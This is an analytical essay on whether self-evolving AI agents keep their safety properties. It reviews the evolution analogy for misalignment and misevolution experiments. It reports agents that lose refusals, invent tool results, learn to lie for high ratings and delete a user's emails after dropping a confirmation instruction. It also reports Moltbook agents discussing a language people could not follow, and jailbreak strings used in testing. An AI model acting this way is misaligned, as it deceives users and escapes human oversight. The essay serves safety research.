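A designer should not rely on an agent to do something good when it departs from the incentives that shaped it. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It may understand that paperclips are trivial, but that does not give it a reason to stop.

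Eliezer Yudkowsky defends premises of this kind in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. He supports the fourth premise by arguing that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and to stop people from interfering. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis has relatively strong philosophical support, and that such machines seem possible even if humans can partly rise above their inborn desires.

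However, the thesis only describes which combinations of ability and goals are possible, not how likely a search is to produce each one. Counting the possible goals does not give those likelihoods either, because a search does not pick goals at random. For example, human desires all have some history of helping people survive and reproduce, and the thirst penalty in Singh and colleagues' experiment helped the agent eat. Concluding that a departure will probably go badly therefore requires a further premise about what searches tend to produce.

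The thesis is also a problem for agents that follow their incentives. Researchers usually cite it to explain why a reward must reflect the full range of human interests, since a powerful agent that faithfully pursues a slightly flawed objective may take extreme measures. In the foraging world, an agent that maximised its offspring would eat the oily seeds and lose its health. Whether departing is worse than obeying therefore depends on both how good the explicit incentives are and where the departure leads.

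### Who judges the outcome?

Humans approve of where their own departure led, but they judge it by values that the departure gave them. If the nectar eaters learned to reason, they might build a culture around nectar and see the pursuit of offspring as a primitive stage they had outgrown. Agents with a taste for leaves might do the same with leaves. If reflective agents tend to approve of their own goals whatever those goals are, their approval is weak evidence that the goals are good.

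Humans don't approve of everything they want, though. Many people with a drug addiction wish they didn't want the drug. People can evidently reject a desire on reflection, but they do so by appealing to other values, such as health or duty to family, which come from the same evolutionary and cultural history.

Addiction also shows that reasoning does not always work against the proxies, because people can use it to satisfy a craving more efficiently as well as to question it. The chemistry that people use to make medicines also lets them concentrate drugs, and the food industry has used similar skills to make sugar cheap.

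Evolution also had no designer who could lose anything when humans stopped pursuing reproduction, whereas AI agents are designed by people, who could. An agent might develop a culture that it values as much as humans value theirs, and that culture might have no place for people. For an agent's departure from its incentives to be good for humans, the agent would have to move towards human values in particular. Human evolution provides no example of this, because there was no designer whose values humans could have moved towards.

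### Would moral realism help?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that if moral realism is correct, a search may be more likely to produce agents that reach the same moral judgements as humans by reasoning. Two groups of mathematicians who never meet can both discover that there are infinitely many primes. If cruelty is wrong in the same objective way, agents with very different histories might discover that too, even when their reasoning leads them away from the incentives that shaped them.

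The first question this would still leave open is whether a search would produce agents that are good at finding moral truths. Yudkowsky points out that reality corrects false beliefs in a way it does not correct goals. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel sees the bridge collapse, but an agent that is wrong about cruelty may never make a false prediction as a result. Neither selection nor training would necessarily correct the agent's mistake.

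An agent might also know what is right and not care. Philosophers disagree about whether a sincere moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it, at least somewhat. If it does not, the paperclip maximiser could agree that its behaviour is wrong and carry on. Moral realism is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis unless moral knowledge also motivates.

The moral truth might not be what people expect. Agents that found it might conclude that some common human practices are seriously wrong, and their designers might regard a morally correct agent as a failure. A good outcome also doesn't require moral realism. If there are no objective moral truths, agents could still acquire human values through training or upbringing among humans.

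### Evolution as a warning

Yudkowsky sees the same history as a warning. He argues that selection optimised human ancestors very strictly for a single simple quantity, inclusive genetic fitness, which is an individual's success in passing on its genes both directly and by helping relatives. Yet humans did not come to pursue it. He concludes that training an AI hard on an exact objective does not create an agent that wants that objective.

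Timing also matters to Yudkowsky's argument. On his account, human behaviour diverged from fitness only late in a 50,000-year rise in human abilities, when contraception, other new technologies and rapid cultural change arrived almost together. Farming had begun much earlier, some 40,000 years into that rise, but an observer of early farmers would have seen people raising children and found little wrong, just as a designer would have found nothing suspicious about agents that ate fruit. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to go through a similar change, in which their abilities carry over to new situations but their alignment does not.

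In 2026, Sheth and colleagues still called evolution a canonical analogy for misalignment, using people's appetite for sugar as their example. They list the development of such drives in open-ended systems as a risk and do not discuss whether it could be desirable.

### Does AI training resemble evolution?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the analogy. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and its alignment breaks down. Pope argues that the human version had causes specific to evolution.

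In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture allowed humans to pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. Developers of large AI models put most of their computing power into a single training run and do not discard billions of learning steps after each small adjustment, so Pope sees no comparable untapped source of progress.

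A second argument concerns goals. In the usual analogy, evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and the modern world tested them in a different one. Pope objects that nobody alive today trained in the ancestral environment. Each person learns from birth, so ancient and modern humans are more like two training runs on different data. Differences in their behaviour therefore do not show how one trained system responds to new inputs.

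This is a good objection to comparing a modern adult with a finished AI model. But inborn rewards, such as pleasure in sweetness, carried over from the old environment to the new one, and a lifetime of learning from an outdated reward can still lead to the wrong behaviour. Critics of Pope also reply that an outer process loses control if it is too slow or too weak to correct what the agents learn, even if it is not billions of times slower than the learning inside it.

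Pope's argument mainly concerns the training of large models and applies less well to some open-ended systems. Ackley and Littman's agents learned during their lifetimes from evaluations they inherited, a two-level arrangement that Pope considers unique to evolution. The hyperagents' written memory lets later versions build on earlier ones' experience, much as culture does. But the imbalance between the levels is far smaller in these systems. Singh and colleagues' agents had lifetimes of 75,000 steps, compared with Pope's figure of 1.2 billion brain updates. Pope also considers a large imbalance an inefficient way to build capable systems, which gives developers a reason to avoid it.

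### Is fitness a target or a measurement?

Another objection is that evolution never optimised humans for fitness. Suppose a breeder wants pale moths and lets all the pale ones breed but only half of the dark ones. If every breeding moth has ten offspring, pale moths average ten and dark moths average five. The pale moths have twice the fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was.

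The trait that selection favours also changes in nature. Dark peppered moths spread in England when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. On this view, selection gave humans many desires, including those for sex and children, and people still act on them, though the balance between them has always varied. Foragers who have to carry their infants, for example, tend to have fewer children than farmers who can put theirs to work. Modern contraception would then be a new way of choosing among desires people already had. An AI trained on one constant goal might even keep that goal more reliably than humans kept any single desire.

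Defenders of the analogy reply that selection favoured whichever colour helped the moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe the target better than either colour does. The reward in hide-and-seek also stayed the same while the behaviour that earned it kept changing.

They add that old desires can produce completely new behaviour. Fear of death and sympathy for the sick are ancient, but nobody could try to eradicate smallpox until people understood how to prevent it. An abstract desire leaves the agent to work out what to do, so new knowledge can change its actions drastically even if the desire stays the same. With smallpox that was fortunate, but an AI with a harmful desire could change its behaviour just as suddenly.

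The two sides largely agree that an agent may stop serving the purpose that shaped it once circumstances change. Part of their disagreement is about whether the analogy with human history gives a strong reason to expect an extreme change in behaviour.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell accepts fitness as the target but counts humans as a success. Measured by the number of copies of human genes, the species has done extremely well. This fairly answers the claim that human intelligence was a disaster for evolution's supposed objective, though it only covers the period so far. It does not show that humans pursue fitness, since the fruit eaters also had many offspring while pursuing sweetness.

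The verdict on humans therefore depends on the aim that each argument assigns to evolution, which had none of its own:

| Aim assigned to evolution | Did humans meet it? |
|---|---|
| Beneficial general intelligence (Ecoffet and colleagues) | Largely, by human standards |
| Many copies of human genes (*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*) | Yes, so far |
| Agents that themselves pursue genetic fitness (Yudkowsky) | No |

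### How much can one species show?

Humans show that strong selection for a quantity does not always produce agents that want it. They are capable agents whose ancestors were under selection for a very long time, yet they mostly want things other than fitness. This holds even if fitness is only a measurement, because humans do not pursue the quantity that best summarises what selection favoured.

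How likely divergence is in AI systems is much harder to infer. Let G be the hypothesis that searches for capable agents generally produce agents with goals of their own, and D the observation that humans diverged. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | D) = P(D | G) P(G) / [P(D | G) P(G) + P(D | not G) P(not G)].

Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief in G and is sure that humans would have diverged if G were true. If they think humans had only a 10% chance of diverging without G, the observed divergence raises their belief to 81%. If they think evolution's peculiarities made divergence 90% likely even without G, their belief rises only to 32%. Yudkowsky's use of the analogy requires an estimate of about 10%, while Pope's explanation implies one above 90%. Critics of Pope point out that people would have been reassured if humans had turned out to pursue fitness, so the opposite result must be some evidence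 for G. They are right unless the result was certain in advance, but the evidence may be very weak.

Only one species is known to have questioned the incentives that shaped it. Even if human evolution were a random draw from all such searches, one divergence in one trial would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any true rate of divergence above 5%. The sample is also biased, since a species that never reflected on its desires would not be discussing the question.

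The human case is even less informative about which direction agents will take when they depart from their incentives. It includes both organised concern for strangers and mass addiction, and people judge these good and bad by standards that have the same origin as the behaviours. Even if the human outcome was good, it came from a particular mixture of inborn desires, long childhoods, and life in groups whose members depended on each other. Nobody knows which of these conditions mattered, or whether an artificial search would need to reproduce them to get agents that care about people.

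## Do safety properties last while a system keeps learning, and can they be restored?

An agent that cares about people when its developers test it may stop caring if it keeps learning afterwards. Sheth and colleagues attribute this problem to the artifacts available for testing, which may not represent the more novel ones that come later.

### The certification problem

Sheth and colleagues define risk from the viewpoint of an observer. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A causes, and M_t the observer's predictive model at time t. The estimated risk of a future artifact is

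R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t].

The observer accepts an artifact as safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* with

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and an observer at step 10 estimates a risk of 0.002 for artifact 20 and 0.03 for artifact 200. Approving the system based on artifact 20 would be a mistake, because the estimated risk for artifact 200 exceeds the threshold.

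Both estimates have the subscript t, so the same observer makes them at the same time. Taken literally, the formula describes an observer who already expects artifact 200 to be too dangerous and could refuse to approve it. It would be worse if the observer estimated 0.002 for both artifacts while the true risk of artifact 200 was 0.03. To capture that case, the formula would have to compare the estimate with the actual risk.

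The inequality also defines a failure but does not prove that one will occur. Novelty makes later artifacts harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful. A program that kept inventing chess openings could surprise people indefinitely without harming anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula for alignment cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a measure of human values.

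A safety certificate can last if it relies on a restriction that all later artifacts share, such as having no connection to the outside world. But limiting the risk of each artifact does not limit the risk of the whole sequence. If each artifact has an independent 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 artifacts will cause it.

An agent can also lose a safety property without any retraining. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that had an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's emails. When its working memory filled up, the mechanism that condensed it dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

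### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether self-evolving agents become less safe as they improve. They call it misevolution when an agent's self-evolution leads to unintended and harmful results. In their description, an agent θ has four parts that can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the sequence of steps it follows. After each task, an evolution function f updates one or more of them:

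θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. The designer chooses f to maximise the agent's total utility, which typically measures only how well it performs its tasks. This leaves a specification gap, because an update that improves performance counts as a success even if it makes the agent less safe. Safety can therefore decline without the agent having cheated, unlike in misalignment that spreads from reward hacking.

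### Changes to the model

The first experiments used Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. A program checks the solutions, so the model needs no human data. Shao and colleagues compared four published models with the versions they started from. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench consist of harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen consists of requests for malicious software. The table gives each model's size as its number of parameters, 7 or 14 billion.

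| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not reported |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not reported |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All four models became less safe on every test. But at least two of them started as base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some of their early answers may have been safe only because they were too poor to do any harm. If so, part of the decline could reflect greater competence rather than lost safety training.

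Two other systems started from models that had already received further training. AgentGen, which trains an agent on planning tasks in environments it generates, also lowered its model's score on a safety test. SEAgent learns to use a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks, and its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs.

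After self-training, SEAgent carried out a request it had previously refused, to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers. Greater competence does not explain why it stopped refusing, although it may explain some increase in completed harmful tasks. An agent that completes more tasks will also tend to complete more harmful ones, and SEAgent's success rate in one code editor had risen from 13.0% to 40.5%.

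Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps, tested the models every ten, and found that safety fell gradually. They inspected the problems and solutions that one model had generated and found nothing harmful, so the model had not learned from bad examples.

Shao and colleagues then trained the original 7-billion-parameter Coder model to imitate the correct solutions from this run, instead of rewarding it for solving problems. This lowered its share of safe answers on HarmBench from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas reinforcement learning had lowered it to 63.5%. Harmless data can evidently make a model less safe, and how much less depends on the training method. They suspect that safety training is shallow and that optimisation for a task easily overwrites it, but they call this experiment preliminary.

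To restore safety, the researchers further trained one evolved model on 1,000 pairs of responses, each labelled to show which response was safer. Self-training had reduced the model's safe answers to HarmBench's 400 requests from 256 (64.0%) to 238 (59.5%), and the further training raised them to 251 (62.75%). These changes are small, and this was one of the base models, so the test provides little evidence about restoring refusals in a model that had learned to refuse.

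### Changes to memory

Memory can have a stronger effect, even though the model stays the same. Shao and colleagues let SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a large Qwen model, work through 50 software problems over three rounds and store the strategies it had learned. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious software in RedCode-Gen. The agent refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

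The two conditions differed in more than experience. The prompt with memory was much longer and encouraged the agent to use strategies from earlier successes. A control with equally long but irrelevant text, or with the same encouragement but no memories, would show how much of the decline came from the memories themselves.

A second experiment tested whether agents follow misleading lessons from their past. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case included three past successes and three past failures, chosen so that the action that had worked before was wrong for the new request. In one medical case, reassurance had pleased earlier patients, but sending them to hospital had not. When a user reported being shot, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured them and suggested deep breathing.

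In one run, the judge marked 191 of 280 responses from seven models as unsafe, ranging from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 out of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any memory, no model gave an unsafe response. The comparison shows that a skewed memory can mislead an agent, but not how often an agent would build up such a memory by itself.

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have missed the problem. Shortly before the change, the agent had received a high rating after refunding a customer who had no good reason for a refund. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings.

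Some of these agents may simply have followed bad incentives. In one evaluator prompt that Shao and colleagues print, the simulated customer has instructions to give a high score only if the salesperson lies about the product. An agent that used its memory better could still learn to lie from such ratings.

Memories can also affect honesty when tools fail. In 30 tasks with broken tools, GPT-4.1 invented results in 60% of cases without memories and 70% with them. The rate for a large Qwen coding model rose from 63.3% to 73.3%. Each increase amounts to only three tasks.

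The remedy for memory was a prompt that told the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules. With this prompt, SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the success rate of attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the 40 misleading cases, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. SE-Agent's performance on software problems stayed at 60%.

### Changes to tools

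Agents can also change by writing tools or adopting other people's. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and encouraged the agent to write a reusable tool. The second involved a possible danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite system files.

On average, the eight models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 56% and the worst, GPT-4o, in 76%. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool had a flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without making necessary checks.

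These figures cover only the second task. They do not measure how often the same models would have written insecure code without a stored tool, so they are evidence of unsafe tools but not necessarily of declining safety. The instructions also offered agents $1,000,000 for solving the task, which may have made them focus on finishing it.

Reuse creates a distinct problem when a tool's original assumptions no longer hold. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data. It later used the same tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could help identify patients. The tool still worked as designed, but the medical records needed more protection.

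To test how models handle outside tools, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples. They asked six models to turn each sample into a tool and counted the refusals. The best model refused only 7.28% of the samples, and two models refused just one each.

This is partly because the instructions told the models to rely mainly on the project's description and use the code only for reference. When Shao and colleagues asked the models to check whether each project was safe, refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% for another. Both models could therefore recognise many of the dangers when asked to check. All of the projects were malicious, so the test does not show how many harmless projects the models would have rejected under the new prompt.

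Shao and colleagues also propose, but did not test, scanning newly written tools for flaws and having a second model check them before each reuse.

### Changes to the workflow

The last pathway changes how the agent combines its steps and leaves the model, memory and tools alone. The program AFlow searches for better workflows by trying variations and recording how well they perform. Starting from a single step that generated an answer, it ran for 20 iterations on programming exercises. The best workflow generated three answers independently and chose among them. Its accuracy on the exercises was 93.3%, up from 81.6%.

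On requests for malicious software, the same change reduced refusals from 36.3% to 5.6% and raised successful attacks from 54.4% to 83.1%. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer. In one example, it picked a version that contacted the attacker's server over one that only simulated the attack.

Selection alone could explain most of the decline. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and its three answers to a request are independent, a selection step that always picks an answer over a refusal would leave refusals in only 0.363³, or about 4.8%, of cases. This is close to the observed 5.6%. A workflow can therefore become much less safe without any change to the model that writes the answers. Real answers to the same request are not fully independent, however, so other changes may also have contributed to the decline.

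The remedy was an instruction to avoid harmful answers when choosing among the three answers to a request. Refusals rose to 13.1%, and successful attacks fell to 77.5%. The instruction could not restore the original safety level if all three answers were already harmful.

### How much safety did the remedies restore?

| What changed | Measure of safety | Before evolution | After evolution | With the remedy |
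|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Outside tools | Malicious projects refused | No earlier measurement | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The remedies recovered 72% of the loss for the model, 28% for memory and 24% for the workflow. The 72% is the least reliable figure because it is based on 13 answers. There was no earlier level to restore for outside tools.

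Most of these results depend on AI models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both the misleading memories and the reused tools, although it was also one of the models tested. It gave itself the worst score of any model on memory, so it did not obviously favour itself there, but it gave itself the best score on tools. Human experts disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 memory cases for each model. On tools, the experts agreed with most of its verdicts on two other models but did not check its verdicts on itself.

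The test set-up alone could also shift refusal rates by ten points. In a separate comparison, before any evolution, the same Qwen model refused 46.3% of RedCode-Gen requests in the memory set-up but 36.3% in the workflow set-up. This difference is larger than the 7.5 points that the workflow remedy recovered, but far smaller than the declines after memory and workflow evolution.

Developers could fully restore SE-Agent's original refusals by deleting its memory, since the model had not changed, but they would also lose its improvement from 46% to 60% on software problems. Ren and colleagues describe an early method for reversing changes, Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm from the 1990s, which undid self-modifications that had not increased the long-term rate of reward. Such an algorithm would probably have kept SE-Agent's memory because it judged changes by reward, whereas a rollback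 meant to protect safety has to be triggered by a measurement of safety.

### Must an isolated society become less safe?

The experiments on individual agents show that safety can decline, but not that it has to. In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot evolve continuously, remain completely isolated and stay safe at the same time.

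They represent human safety standards by a distribution π*, which gives every possible text its ideal probability. The state Θ_t contains the parameters of all the agents at round t. In each round, the society generates N samples of text, possibly filters them by its own criteria, and trains every agent on the result. It is isolated if the next state depends on human standards only through the current state:

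P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, π*) = P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t).

A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t).

I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For this to make sense, π* has to be uncertain, as it would be to a stranger who does not know what humans value and studies the agents to find out. The inequality means that the stranger cannot learn more about human values from the agents of round 100 than from the agents of round 1. If the agents never learned that people dislike a certain kind of joke, they cannot discover this by talking only to each other.

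This part of the argument is sound, but the inequality allows the two sides to be equal. Suppose a safety rule consists of one bit, for example whether or not agents may share passwords, and both answers are equally likely. Each generation copies the rule from the previous one and makes a mistake with probability e. After n generations, the probability of having the wrong rule is eₙ = [1 − (1 − 2e)ⁿ]/2, and the remaining information is

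Iₙ = 1 + eₙ log₂ eₙ + (1 − eₙ) log₂(1 − eₙ).

With a 5% error rate, 0.71 bits remain after one generation and only 0.09 after ten. With no errors, the full bit remains forever.

The society can also slow the loss without outside help. Suppose each generation makes three independent copies of the rule and follows the majority. The error rate per generation falls from 5% to 0.7%, and 0.64 bits remain after ten generations. A read-only file would preserve the rule for as long as the file stayed intact. The society would still be isolated, since the file contains only what the society knew at the start.

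### From "cannot gain" to "must lose"

Wang and colleagues' second argument that information should disappear is that training on a finite sample can miss rare behaviour. If a safe behaviour has probability p, the chance that none of N samples contains it is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is 37%. When the samples contain no example of a behaviour, training gives the agent no direct reason to maintain it.

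They then assume that when neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears in the sample, the behaviour's probability falls on average by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term. The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, which may hold for many training methods but does not follow from the inequality. The theorem also starts from a safe behaviour that has already become very rare in the society, without showing that this has to happen. The corollary therefore states only that isolated self-evolution "typically" moves towards less safety, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title.

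Chance alone can make the society lose a behaviour without making the society more dangerous. If each round exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample and favours no behaviour over another, a behaviour that makes up 0.1% of the output has the same expected share in the next round. But once it disappears it cannot return, and its chance of eventually disappearing is 99.9%. An equally rare harmful behaviour has the same chance of disappearing. Harmful behaviour gains an advantage only if something favours it, such as a utility that measures only task performance.

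The measure of safety adds another difficulty. Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the society's output P_t with the ideal:

D(π* ‖ P_t) = Σ π*(z) log[π*(z)/P_t(z)].

Suppose the ideal distribution gives two harmless answers a probability of 50% each. One society gives the first answer 99% of the time and the second 1%. Another gives each of these answers 45% of the time and a harmful answer the other 10%. The divergence (using natural logarithms) is 1.61 for the first society and 0.11 for the second. By this measure, the first society is much less safe because it lacks variety, even though it never gives a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish a shift towards harmful output from a collapse within the safe set, but both increase the divergence.

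Mutual information also cannot distinguish a decline in safe behaviour from a decline in knowledge, because agents can know about human values without acting on them. A society of agents could retain all its information about human standards and use it to avoid detection. Agents that had forgotten everything and stopped producing output would do no harm.

### Evidence from experiments and Moltbook

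Wang and colleagues also tested two kinds of self-evolving systems built on the small model Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and both learned from the results through reinforcement learning. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers tried to get harmful answers to 50 requests by adding character strings chosen to defeat the model's safeguards. They also tested the systems on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

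Both systems became easier to manipulate and less truthful. In the reinforcement learning system, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The memory system's resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the summaries passed on errors.

These declines are consistent with the theory but do not establish that isolation caused them. Wang and colleagues report no control group that kept evolving with outside feedback about safety. SE-Agent learned from software problems that people had written, and its refusals also fell sharply, so outside data do not automatically preserve safety. The data may have to contain information about safety.

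The remaining evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined it and wrote doctrines. In reply to a post about destroying human civilisation, agents added details instead of objecting. Other agents discussed replacing English with 256 logical symbols, which would have made their conversations harder for people to follow.

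Wang and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so the cases do not show how common such behaviour is or whether it became more common over time. Some are also open to other interpretations. Inventing a religion, for example, could be role-play. When an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others joined in the joke but also gave sensible security advice, warning readers not to use the key and recommending that it be replaced. Wang and colleagues still classify the exchange as collusion. Sheth and colleagues cite a separate study that found behavioural drift and adaptation to incentives on Moltbook, which is more direct evidence of change over time.

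The theorem concerns agents that retrain on their society's own output without any outside influence, so Moltbook is not a good test of it either. Agents on Moltbook reply to one another but do not necessarily train on each other's posts, and people can configure the agents or post through them.

Wang and colleagues propose four remedies: an outside verifier that filters the training data, regular resets to a safe version, more diversity, and the removal of old or harmful memories. They tested none of them. By their own inequality, only human reviewers, an outside verifier or outside data could add information about human values. A reset can recover information the society once had, if someone kept the earlier version. Deleting the oldest memories could make matters worse, because these may include the original safety instructions. The agent that deleted emails lost its instruction in a similar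 way.

### Does a group of safe agents stay safe?

Sheth and colleagues argue that agents, tools and environments can each be well aligned and still produce harmful results together. They do not test this directly, but a simple example shows that it is possible. Suppose a server can handle 500 requests per minute and each agent may send up to ten. The server can handle 50 agents, but 100 can overload it even if they all follow the rule.

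A group's decision rule also affects how often it approves harmful actions. Suppose three agents each approve a harmful action by mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must approve an action, the group approves a harmful one 0.1% of the time. If one approval is enough, it does so 27.1% of the time. The workflow that AFlow found resembled the second arrangement, because its selection step could choose a harmful answer even if only one of the candidates was harmful. If the three agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, the error rate is 10% under either rule, and adding more copies does not help.

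Testing every group soon becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and 20 can form more than a million. If one of the ten agents then changes itself, the results for the 511 groups that include it are out of date. Other agents may also adapt to the change, as the hiders and seekers did to each other's strategies. This is one reason researchers propose continuous evaluation.

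A more optimistic view is that interacting agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves without imposed rules. Sheth and colleagues describe this as the idea that open-ended systems could discover stable arrangements that benefit everyone. Agents that meet repeatedly can have reasons to avoid harming each other, and an agent that notices a dangerous mistake may warn the others, as some did on Moltbook when they saw the access key.

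Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination does not show that a group regulates itself reliably. Agents that cooperate in a controlled experiment may behave differently over longer periods or with fewer constraints, and the same group dynamics can amplify failures. Who benefits from the cooperation also matters. Companies that agree to keep prices high cooperate at their customers' expense, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together effectively.

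## Can an open-ended search be steered without losing its creativity?

If designers cannot rely on a group of agents to regulate itself, they have to steer the search that produces the agents. People use open-ended search to find ideas they would not have thought of, so they cannot check the consequences of those ideas in advance. Sheth and colleagues add that a rule for guiding the search may stop working once the agents and environments have changed.

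Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The controlled society would probably make much less progress, but the free one might publish a better way to make biological weapons. Restrictions can slow progress in software too. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved far less when it kept no archive of weaker agents, so a rule that limits what a search can build on may remove useful stepping stones as well as dangers.

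### Can speed, novelty and safety all improve?

Sheth and colleagues argue that an open-ended system cannot maximise speed, novelty and safety at the same time. Speed is the rate at which the system produces new artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. According to the paper, improving any two of these necessarily makes the third worse.

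The paper asserts this trade-off without deriving it. Its definition of open-endedness mentions neither speed nor harm, so the trade-off cannot follow from that definition alone. The paper supports the claim with the example of OpenClaw. Within 60 days of launch, the agent reportedly had more than 300,000 users and its registry of community-made skills had grown to over 5,400 entries, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. These figures fit the claim, but the paper does not compare OpenClaw with a slower release. Careless programming might have left just as many flaws in a registry that took years to grow.

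It is plausible that no system can maximise safety, speed and novelty at once. A system that produces nothing harms nobody, for example, but it has no speed or novelty. The claim that improving any two must worsen the third is much stronger, and it is false whenever a search is wasting effort.

Suppose a researcher tests robot designs on real hardware. Each test takes one minute, repairing a crashed robot takes another four, and half of the designs crash. Each design takes three minutes on average, so the researcher tests 20 per hour, of which 10 crash and 10 work. If a new rule rejects designs with known faults and only one tested design in ten crashes, the average falls to 1.4 minutes. The researcher now tests about 43 designs per hour, of which about 4 crash and 39 work. The rule makes the search faster and safer, and it reduces novelty only if it also rejects unusual designs that would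 have worked.

Once the easy improvements have been made, a trade-off appears between safety and output. A further inspection that takes one minute and halves the remaining crashes would raise the average time to 2.2 minutes. Crashes would fall from about four per hour to about one, but working designs would fall from 39 to 26. The trade-off is therefore plausible for a search that is already efficient, while designers of other searches may be able to improve safety without producing fewer working designs.

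### Constraints that speed up discovery

Several experiments have found that a constraint can help a search. In 2010, Lehman and Stanley extended novelty search with minimal criteria, conditions that a candidate must meet before it can reproduce. When robots evolve in an open area, ordinary novelty search may keep collecting new ways to wander off in the wrong direction. A minimal criterion could exclude every robot that leaves the area, so that the search looks for new behaviours only within it. In two maze tasks, this method found solutions more consistently than either ordinary novelty search or directed search.

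Someone has to choose the criteria, however, and suitable ones can be hard to define. A strict criterion may also exclude every candidate in the first generation, so none can reproduce. The researcher then has to start from a genome that already meets the criterion, which may require a separate search.

Constrained novelty search keeps candidates that violate its constraints instead of discarding them. *Enhancements to constrained novelty search* applied two algorithms of this kind to maps for strategy games, where a map might be infeasible because the players cannot reach each other. Both algorithms keep feasible and infeasible maps in separate populations, so an infeasible map does not compete with feasible ones and can survive long enough to produce feasible offspring. Under certain conditions, the algorithms produced larger and more diverse sets of feasible maps than earlier methods.

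*Constrained novelty search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2015) describes algorithms that search both the feasible and the infeasible space. They deliberately evaluate candidates that break the rules and constrain only what the search delivers. This works well for game maps because a bad map on a computer hurts nobody, but it would be a poor way to avoid dangerous robots.

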